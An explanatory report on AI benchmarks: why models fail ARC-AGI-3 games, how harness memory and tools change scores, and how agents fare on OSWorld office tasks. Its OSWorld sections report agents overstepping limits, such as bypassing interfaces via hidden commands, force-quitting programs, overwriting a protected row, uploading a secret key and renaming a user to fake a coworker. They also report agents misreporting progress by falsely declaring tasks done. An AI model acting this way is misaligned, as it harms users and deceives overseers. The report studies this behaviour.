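To find out why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did so badly, ARC Prize studied 160 of their replays and reasoning records. It wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents look for places where the models' reasoning departed from it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so ARC Prize examined a separate run designed to make the model explain its reasoning. The model may have played differently in that run than in the scored one.

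The most common error was to notice what an action did without seeing how it helped to win. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step which key rotates the container, and by its sixth which key applies paint. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it found the correct operation, rotating a piece and then placing it, but used it toward the wrong goal.

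The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Sokoban and many others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. Knowledge from training, which helps models in most tasks, hurt here because the model inferred the rules of the whole game from a resemblance on the screen and wasted actions testing moves from the wrong game.

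Sometimes a model completed a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the next one required the player to match shapes and push them. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game, where the first of seven levels carries only 1/28 of the weight.

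Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but did not commit to any of them. In ar25, a game about reflection, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly and then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Opus 4.8 got further, clearing three levels of dc22 before it failed on the fourth. It spent about 490 actions there, switching between five theories that contradicted one another. The harness discarded the models' earlier reasoning, which may have contributed to such errors, so the replays alone can't show how much was due to the models.

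### Compact notes and fewer actions

Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. It translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra took this further. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and one of Astra's notes reads:

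`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. The note is a plan to extend the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or the player's position and direction on a given turn. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Such notes should be especially useful in the Standard harness, where a model loses whatever it does not write down. They are a plausible reason for Astra's success there, although ARC Prize did not test their effect separately.

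ARC Prize measured how many actions Astra took in its Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could solve. It now finds that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics.

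Astra's advantage in actions is partly due to the scoring, which doesn't count how long a model reasons before each move. The human testers had limited time and no scratch pad, and ARC Prize paid them for finishing games, not for using few actions. The score also excludes cost. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

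Action efficiency also does not count any practice Astra had before the test, and how much it had is hard to know. ARC Prize made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones, so they are better protected than the grid puzzles against training on similar material. But the paper acknowledges that a developer could train a model on many invented lookalike games, and ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did so.

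### Which harness produced the near-perfect scores

ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 was the first model to reach 100% and that users were complaining of faults in it.

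These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter harness, but ARC Prize's list does not label them by harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results use either that harness or the Standard one, and the list mixes the two. Its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a Standard score, while its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's best Provider Adapter run (99.9%) and is far above Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness. A Standard score above 97% in October or November would have been a very large advance on that 62.7%.

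Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played in different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is a large improvement, but Astra still missed more than a third of the possible score.

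### Models that can do the grids but not the games

Like Inkling 2 Small, some other smaller or cheaper models do well on ARC-AGI-2 but make almost no progress in the games. The figures in the table come from ARC Prize's list and include Claude Sonnet 5.5's for comparison.

| Model (autumn 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
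| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |

Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 are about two points apart on the grids and 70 points apart in the games. One possible explanation is that practice on similar puzzles raised the smaller models' grid scores without making them much better at learning unfamiliar rules. The games also require things the grids do not, such as finding the goal and keeping track of what happened many moves ago.

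Differences between harnesses could explain part of the contrast, since the list doesn't show which harness each model used. GPT-5.6 Sol also had a high grid score and a low game score, and it did much better in the games once OpenAI changed the harness. A low score in the table is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than it appears. But these models have not shown that they can learn the games, so progress at the frontier does not yet extend to AI models in general.

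### What ARC Prize does not claim

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what frontier models can do, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that anyone had achieved AGI.

Its main reason for caution is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who has found a rule can rely on it. The designers also set a fixed goal for each level, and the game confirms when the player reaches it. ARC Prize says this does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation.

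## How much of a failure comes from the test setup

A model looks incapable when a test fails to elicit, or bring out, an ability the model already has. This happened on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with at least two models, whose scores rose by 25 points or more when testers changed how the harness handled memory. But some harnesses do part of the task for the model, and a score alone doesn't show whether the harness did that or brought out the model's own ability.

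### What a harness decides

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) divides a harness into four parts: context and state, control of the agent's loop, the interface for actions, and verification and recovery. Choices about any of them can cause or prevent a failure.

Memory is especially important in long games. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Each ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so a window of 175,000 characters holds at most about 42 screens. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even the shortest games that its agent consistently completed took about 160 to 210 actions. When the window fills, a harness can delete the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or keep everything in a file that the model can search.

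The harness also determines which tools a model has. By default, ARC Prize does not let models run code in its tests. An agent that can run code can store a map of a maze and calculate a route through it, while a model without tools has to work out the route in words.

Limits on actions also matter. The Standard harness carries out one action per reply, whereas Fox and colleagues let their agents submit up to 20, so that an agent could carry out a short plan without reconstructing it after each move. In their tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% with a limit of 500 actions per game and 97.4% with a limit of 2,000, counting the better of two runs.

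Even error handling can affect a score. When a model sends an invalid structured reply, ARC Prize's software tries again. If it counted the reply as a lost move instead, a formatting mistake would look like bad play.

According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, when the same model runs in different production harnesses, its most common failures depend on the harness rather than the model family. These failures include repeating a command that doesn't work and stopping before testing the result. Seeing a model fail in these ways in one harness is therefore weak evidence that the model is at fault.

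### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. In the replays, the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI suspected that the harness caused this by deleting the model's reasoning and its oldest messages.

OpenAI rebuilt the test using its own API and turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it also uses in its products. Compaction summarizes old context instead of deleting it. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

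Retained reasoning helps because a plan usually takes several moves. Suppose a model plans to rotate a container twice and then apply paint. In ARC Prize's harness, after the first rotation it could see that move and any brief note it had written, but not the reasoning behind the plan. It had to interpret the game again before every move, which used up output and gave it many chances to reach a different conclusion. With its reasoning retained, it could continue with the plan.

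Compaction helps because the oldest messages are often the ones in which the player learned the controls. A summary can keep the information that a certain key rotates the container while discarding dozens of screens. Compaction also frees space in the context window, and OpenAI says models perform slightly worse when the window is fuller.

OpenAI reports one score for both changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also ran the experiment itself, on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in ARC Prize's harness, which fits the first description.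 OpenAI's experiment is therefore good evidence that the settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but not that the model was better than Opus 5.

Even with these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

### Astra with and without its memory

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September provide stronger evidence, because ARC Prize ran them itself on hidden games. It tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. The table gives the scores for the semi-private set, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

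| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

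With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On these games, keeping track of what had happened helped more than thinking harder about each move. The result may not hold for harder games, since all the Provider Adapter scores are too close to 100% to show much benefit from extra reasoning.

The bottom row also gives a clue about why the Provider Adapter harness works. If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at that setting, the harness had none to preserve, so something else must have caused the difference of more than 60 points. The most likely cause is how the harness handles the rest of the conversation, including the use of summaries, but ARC Prize did not test this separately.

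Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At the low setting, some of that thinking would move into the hidden reasoning and be lost. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

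Forgetting also raised costs. Every run in the Standard harness cost more than every run in the Provider Adapter harness. On the games Astra solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

The model's improvement still mattered, since Astra's compact notes probably helped it work within a harness that had caused earlier models to fail. How much a poor harness lowers performance therefore depends partly on how well the model can work around it.

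### Agents that keep a log and write code

Other researchers went further and gave models tools. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize worked with a Duke University team whose harness let a model write Python code to search its own history. The team developed the harness on three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on public games the team had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without the harness and 97.1% with it, but scored 0% on bp35 either way.

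*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of engineered harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. This is too strong, because the harness did carry over to tr87, which was not one of the three games used in development, though it did not carry over to another unseen game. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the screens and send valid moves, so an inability to do either was not the reason for its earlier zero.

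The Duke researchers' later harness, PRO-LONG, is simpler. It records every screen, action and result in a log, which the agent searches with code. Fox and colleagues tested the same coding agent with and without the log. Over all 25 public games, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%, and it raised the scores of two Claude models by similar amounts.

GPT-5.5's score depended on which tools it had. It scored 23.1% when it had the log but could only read files, 27.2% with text search added, and 38.3% with Python as well. Letting it write and edit files, which agents normally do to keep notes, added only 2.9 points. A complete record and a good way to search it helped more than letting the model choose what to write down.

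The log helped little in games where the current screen shows almost everything the player needs. It helped a great deal in m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze simultaneously. The agent wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move and searched for routes, some more than 50 actions long. The agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

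Another advantage of code over written notes is that an agent can test it. In the game s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator, replayed its recorded actions through it, and revised a rule after comparing the predicted screens with the real ones. A written note gives no such sign when it is wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. Its successors used the PRO-LONG loop and stored working programs instead.

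A similar method works with a small open-source model. The Duck, a harness by Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition on Kaggle. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B on local hardware and treats each game as a coding problem. The model receives the game as Python variables, examines it with code, takes an action and checks the result. The harness deletes old messages, as ARC Prize's did, but the model also works in a live Python session, which can hold information outside the conversation. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse, and that Tufa Labs credits its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text.

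Better memory and tools do not make every model play well. OpenClaw, a general agent harness that ARC Prize adapted for the games, allowed memory and code execution but scored only 5.2% in May 2026, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. In PRO-LONG, Claude Fable 5 eventually made progress on bp35, which only two of 14 human testers finished. It averaged 97.4% across 25 equally weighted games, and no game can score above 100%, so it must have scored at least 35% on each. By then the model, the harness and the action limit had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

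Some of the remaining failures come from unreliability. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs in PRO-LONG, but scored 60.1% when Fox and colleagues counted only its best run on each game. It could therefore do well on a good number of games that it usually played badly.

### Where the choice of harness matters less

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the harness affects ARC-AGI-3 results so much because the original setup removed information the player needed. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness with persistent files, a live Python session and the ability to start further agents. The paper reports a rise from 30% to 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, with the caveats that the lower figure comes from ARC Prize's published results and that the comparison does not isolate the harness's effect.

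Their tests with long documents and coding tasks are more informative about ordinary use. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in Prime Agent and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, were within 0.05 of each other on all nine tasks. Claude Opus 5 also did about equally well in Prime Agent and in Anthropic's harness, except on one long reasoning task, where its score was 0.16 higher in Prime Agent. The open model GLM-5.2 gained much more from Prime Agent on some tasks, but its comparison harness was not one its developer had built for it.

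Karten and colleagues also gave three models an AI research task, which was to find ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The models worked differently depending on the harness, and they ran more experiments of their own in Prime Agent. But the choice of harness had little effect on their final results compared with random variation between runs. Once a harness preserves what a model needs, switching to another good one may change little.

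### The dispute over fair testing

In its April paper, ARC Prize defended its minimal interface by comparing the model to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no external tools. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the intelligence of the people who design a harness, and to give every company identical conditions.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, so it recommends testing its models with the same settings it trains and sells them with. Karten and colleagues similarly argue that a model should fail a test only because the task is beyond it, not because the harness lost information or stopped too early.

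The comparison with human testers supports OpenAI's position on memory, because the testers could remember their earlier thoughts after each move, even without a scratch pad. The comparison does not support adding a Python session, because the testers had no similar tool. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG, where the model built maze solvers and other programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

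Testing models under identical conditions is also harder than it seems. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* holds that no single fixed harness is best for every model. The Decoder reported a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, the common harness put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

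Letting companies choose the conditions has risks, however. ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. According to The Next Web, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Choosing the best effort level had little effect on Astra's headline score, since even the worst Provider Adapter run reached 96.7%, but it could matter a lot for a less consistent model.

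Chollet's answer to OpenAI in July narrowed the disagreement. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now reports two scores. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same constraints, and the Provider Adapter score is more useful for predicting what a customer can get from a model.

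### A rule for reading scores

Chollet's distinction suggests crediting a model with the ability it shows in a general harness, but not in a task-specific one, because a task-specific harness supplies the ability itself. A harness is general if people did not design it around the task and it contains nothing about the task's rules, goals or solutions. One way to check is to test whether it also helps with unrelated tasks.

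The clearest example of a harness supplying the ability being tested is one that ARC Prize released to show that this can happen. It scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so the score doesn't measure the model's ability. OpenAI's settings clearly don't supply that ability, since they were already part of its products and contain no information about the games.

PRO-LONG mostly passes the test. Its developers had worked on ARC-AGI-3, but its prompt is only about 30 lines long. It also helps in NetHack, a dungeon game in which a run can take more than 10,000 actions. When GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, its best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Fox and colleagues also compared PRO-LONG with WorldModeler, whose prompt is about 600 lines long and includes instructions to build a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1%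 and PRO-LONG scored 41.2%, but WorldModeler used almost six times as many tokens. Detailed human advice therefore seems to have added little to what the model could work out with a log and Python.

Only some of the Kaggle winners satisfy the rule. The Duck leaves the strategy to the model, but the runner-up, Reki, is set up to favour clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. This bias comes from human knowledge of how such games tend to work, so any points it earns are not evidence of the model's ability to explore.

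In the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the claim by Symbolica's developers that their harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet answered that its prompts were entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3. The dispute matters less than it appears to, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached a similar score without Symbolica's prompts, with 42.4% in PRO-LONG compared with 39.0% in Symbolica's harness.

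The rule has to cover the contents of a harness's memory as well as its software. Agno, a company that sells agent software, reports that a small model's score rose from 37.33% to 96.42% when it could use a stronger model's notes on what that model had learned. The software could be used for any task, but the notes contained what the small model would otherwise have had to discover. A company that wants cheap automation may not mind, but the score is not evidence that the small model can learn unfamiliar games.

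The same problem arises in robotics. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a study in which AI models wrote programs to control robots. None of the twelve frontier models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without human-designed building blocks, which supplied part of the skill. Giving the models more computation during the task also narrowed the gap, and this would count as elicitation because it is a general method. Robocurve, a start-up that has piloted a test of a frontier model on a real robot, warns that models can look strong in simulation but do much worse on physical machines, according to Y Combinator.

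The rule is least decisive when a harness is general but does a large share of the work. In m0r0, the model chose the method and wrote the program, but Python carried out a search that the model might not have been able to do unaided. This showed that the model could solve the game with a computer, but not that it could have planned the route without one. The first ability is usually the relevant one for judging whether AI can do office work or research, because people in those jobs have computers too.

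## Everyday and office work on a computer

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software, such as an email program or a spreadsheet, on a person's behalf. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on short tasks of this kind. Early models failed almost all of them, but by August 2026 the best agents scored higher than the people the benchmark's designers had tested. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, consists of much longer jobs, and agents still leave most of them unfinished.

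### From screenshot to click

The model receives an instruction and a screenshot, then replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing text or using a keyboard shortcut. The harness carries out the action, pauses while the software responds, and sends the model a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. The model does not see what happens between screenshots.

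Many agents can also run terminal commands or write code, so they don't have to work as a person would. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 27% of the agents' actions were clicks, 25% were terminal commands and 14% were waiting.

A program grades each task by inspecting what the agent leaves behind, such as files, settings and website records. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes how the group behind the benchmark repaired it, gives the example of double-spacing the first two paragraphs of a document. The grading program checks the spacing in the saved document, regardless of whether the agent used a menu or a script. Even this check is hard to write fairly, because the blank line between the paragraphs may or may not end up double-spaced, depending on how the agent selected the text, and both results are reasonable.

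### The first OSWorld and its human baseline

The OSWorld benchmark appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks in real desktop software. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and involves only one or two applications. The agent either passes or fails each task. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the human baseline in the original paper, *OSWorld*. They had computer science students attempt every task, and the students completed 72.36%. The students had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before, so an experienced user of each program would probably do better.

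Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. By July 2025, XLANG Lab had collected about 300 reported problems. Websites had blocked the agents as robots or removed a button that a task required. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some graders rejected correct answers. In one task, the designers had assumed that nobody could change the background of a code editor, but agents did it with an extension. XLANG Lab spent about two months on repairs, mostly to the graders, and released the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified.

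It kept the human figure of about 72% from the original study. People might well have scored higher on the repaired tasks, since the new graders accept correct answers that the old ones rejected. If so, the comparison somewhat overstates how well the agents do relative to people.

The table uses the verified results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official records. Some agents combine a model with extra software, and others are a model working from screenshots alone.

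| Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o3 | 23.0% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, with ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent, with one attempt | 74.5% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Agent S3 passed the baseline by a fraction of a point in December 2025, but it needed ten attempts at each task. HIPPO Agent passed it two months later with one attempt per task. The highest score on the leaderboard is 90.2%, from an agent by the company Intelligence Indeed. Early scores were low partly because of the test conditions. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% with a limit of 15 steps and 23.0% with a limit of 100.

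### Workflows that take hours

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, each a complete piece of work. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. A tool call is a request to the harness, such as to click or run a command.

In one task, an agent must claim a researcher's expenses for attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The agent must read the reimbursement policy to find the account code for each type of expense. It then must find the flight and accommodation receipts in an inbox, check them against a bank account, assemble the attachments and complete the claim form. The form also requires an employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim.

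The designers built 31 websites for such tasks, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank, because real websites change and block bots. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent can question a simulated user, played by a language model that is given only certain facts about the task.

Two people independently completed each task during its development, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an ordinary office worker would succeed. Many tasks are everyday ones, such as booking a hotel or updating a calendar. Others involve designing circuit boards, reconstructing a machine part in engineering software or marking up medical images. Most people could not do these without training, so an AI's failure at them is not evidence of a generality gap.

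### Two scores for the same work

Yuan and colleagues divide each task into checkpoints, about 27 on average, and give each one a share of the task's credit. Programs check most of them, and a language model judges the rest, which carry about 12% of the credit. If s is the share of the credit that an agent earns on a task, the benchmark's two scores are:

partial score = average of s over all tasks

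binary completion = share of tasks for which s = 1

Suppose that an agent files five expense claims, each with ten equal checkpoints, such as entering the right amount and attaching the right receipt.

| Claim | Checkpoints met | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| B | 8 of 10 | No |
| C | 6 of 10 | No |
| D | 3 of 10 | No |
| E | 0 of 10 | No |

The agent has met 27 of the 50 checkpoints, for a partial score of 54%. But it has finished only one claim in five, so its binary completion is 20%. Claim B looks nearly done, but the finance department will send it back if it lacks a receipt and has the wrong account code. Correcting it could take a person two minutes or an hour, depending on how hard the mistakes are to find. The partial score therefore doesn't measure how much human work the agent has saved.

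The best result in the paper was close to this invented one. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, or about 22, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much output as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed over 50% more tasks.

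A single missed checkpoint makes a task incomplete, and small error rates compound over a long job. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but 5% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. None of the four models in this comparison finished any of the 17 longest tasks.

GPT-5.5 also failed to finish about three quarters of the shortest tasks, so length explains only part of the difficulty. Yuan and colleagues found that only 11% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were easy for agents, while 44% were hard. This group may have contained as few as nine tasks, so the percentages are rough. The hard tasks tended to require quick reactions or careful checking of pictures and video, which people do without much effort.

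### How the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues examined the agents' runs and concluded that when the agents failed, they had usually performed individual actions well, such as clicking or writing code, but lost track of the task as a whole.

They often dropped a requirement partway through a task. One task asked for an animation in WPS Presentation, a program similar to PowerPoint, based on a video tutorial. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the tutorial's techniques, including a transition called Morph, but delivered a series of finished pictures instead of the editable objects the task required.

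Agents also missed information that arrived while they were working. In another task, an accountant's agent fills in a purchase order form following rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice these messages and correct entries that were right when it made them. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the form's structure but missed one of the later approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

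Some agents guessed when they should have asked the user. In one task, an applicant for a US visa document needs to show $18,000 in funds, but the bank certificate on the computer shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped, asked the user about the shortfall and finished the application with a corrected certificate. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent asks when it should.

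The researcher's expense claim shows how agents lose track of what they have found. In one run of 493 steps, the agent read the policy, matched the receipts to the bank records and found the employee number in the earlier claim. But it submitted the claim with an error in the daily allowance and some attachment images missing, and earned 76% of the credit. Yuan and colleagues attribute such errors to agents keeping their findings only in their reasoning, which the system compresses as the task goes on. Lost memory also caused failures on ARC-AGI-3, and changing the harness removed many of them. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better memory would have the same effect on office work.

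Checking the work would catch many of these mistakes, but the agents seldom did it well. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared the task done in 90 of its 108 runs and ran out of steps or time in only one, so a larger step limit would have helped it very little.

### When the interface or the grader is at fault

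A hotel booking task shows a limit of working from screenshots. Before choosing a hotel, the agent must close an advertisement that drifts across the page. A person would do this with little difficulty, but by the time the model has located the close button and the harness has clicked, the advertisement has moved. Yuan and colleagues point out that more reasoning can't solve this problem, because the agent always acts on an old screenshot.

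GPT-5.5 got full marks on this task by bypassing the interface. It read the website's code, found a hidden command that opens the checkout page, and sent that command. In another task, playing Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, it wrote a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. These solutions show programming skill, but not the ability to use a moving interface. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, sometimes by force-quitting programs or changing system settings.

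An AI agent may complete a task fully and still do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for a programming project but uploaded a secret access key along with the code. A separate safety check detected the upload but didn't affect the score.

Grading errors may also make agents look worse than they are. Opus 4.7 lost credit on its visa application because the grader mishandled the format of a correct answer. For about 40% of the runs by each of the two models, GPT-5.5 judged that the failure might involve a fault in the environment or a mismatch between the agent's result and what the grader recorded, and people then checked these judgements. A run could have several problems, so we can't tell how many more tasks the agents would have finished without these faults.

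Yuan and colleagues' central diagnosis is that agents are weakest when they must recover or keep track of information that is not in front of them. This diagnosis also needs some caution, because it comes mainly from reading the runs and the raw scores do not clearly support it. Opus 4.7 had a higher partial score on tasks that depend on unstated information (50.4%) than on tasks that need visual precision (43.9%). They warn that a task can fail for reasons unrelated to its category, which makes the raw scores hard to interpret and means that the diagnosis depends on the reviewers' judgement.

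### Scores since June

Newer models finish considerably more of the tasks. Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% binary completion on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Steel.dev's leaderboard collects figures that companies report themselves. Dates and test conditions differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Source |
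|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev |

The leading result is uncertain because Snorkel AI lists a second result for Opus 5 at the same setting, 31.4% binary completion, without explaining the difference. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 108 tasks, so the results may leave out some tasks or average several runs. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 come from a version with modified tasks and grading.

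GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the completion rates. OpenAI reports that Astra reached it in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% in about 75 minutes. These times come from a simulation, and Steel.dev notes that OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline. Other agents with partial scores of 69% to 74% completed 28% to 39% of the tasks. As a rough guess, Astra's completion rate may be in a similar range.

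Full-completion scores have therefore appeared for several recent models, but Snorkel AI's leaderboard has none for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

Cost has also fallen. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on average, or roughly $350 per finished task. Simular, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, reports $15.70 per attempt for its agent Sai, or about $56 per finished task.

### Tests of whole jobs

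OSWorld 2.0 focuses on operating software through its visual interface. Other benchmarks test whether an agent can do an employee's or freelancer's work by any means.

An early example is TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm that Frank Xu and colleagues released in December 2024. It has chat, file storage and project-management systems, and language models play the agent's coworkers. The 175 tasks include programming, finance and personnel work. The best agent at launch, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of them. One agent could not find the coworker it needed to consult, so it gave another user that coworker's name. In OSWorld 2.0, some agents that met an obstacle took a similar shortcut by bypassing the interface.

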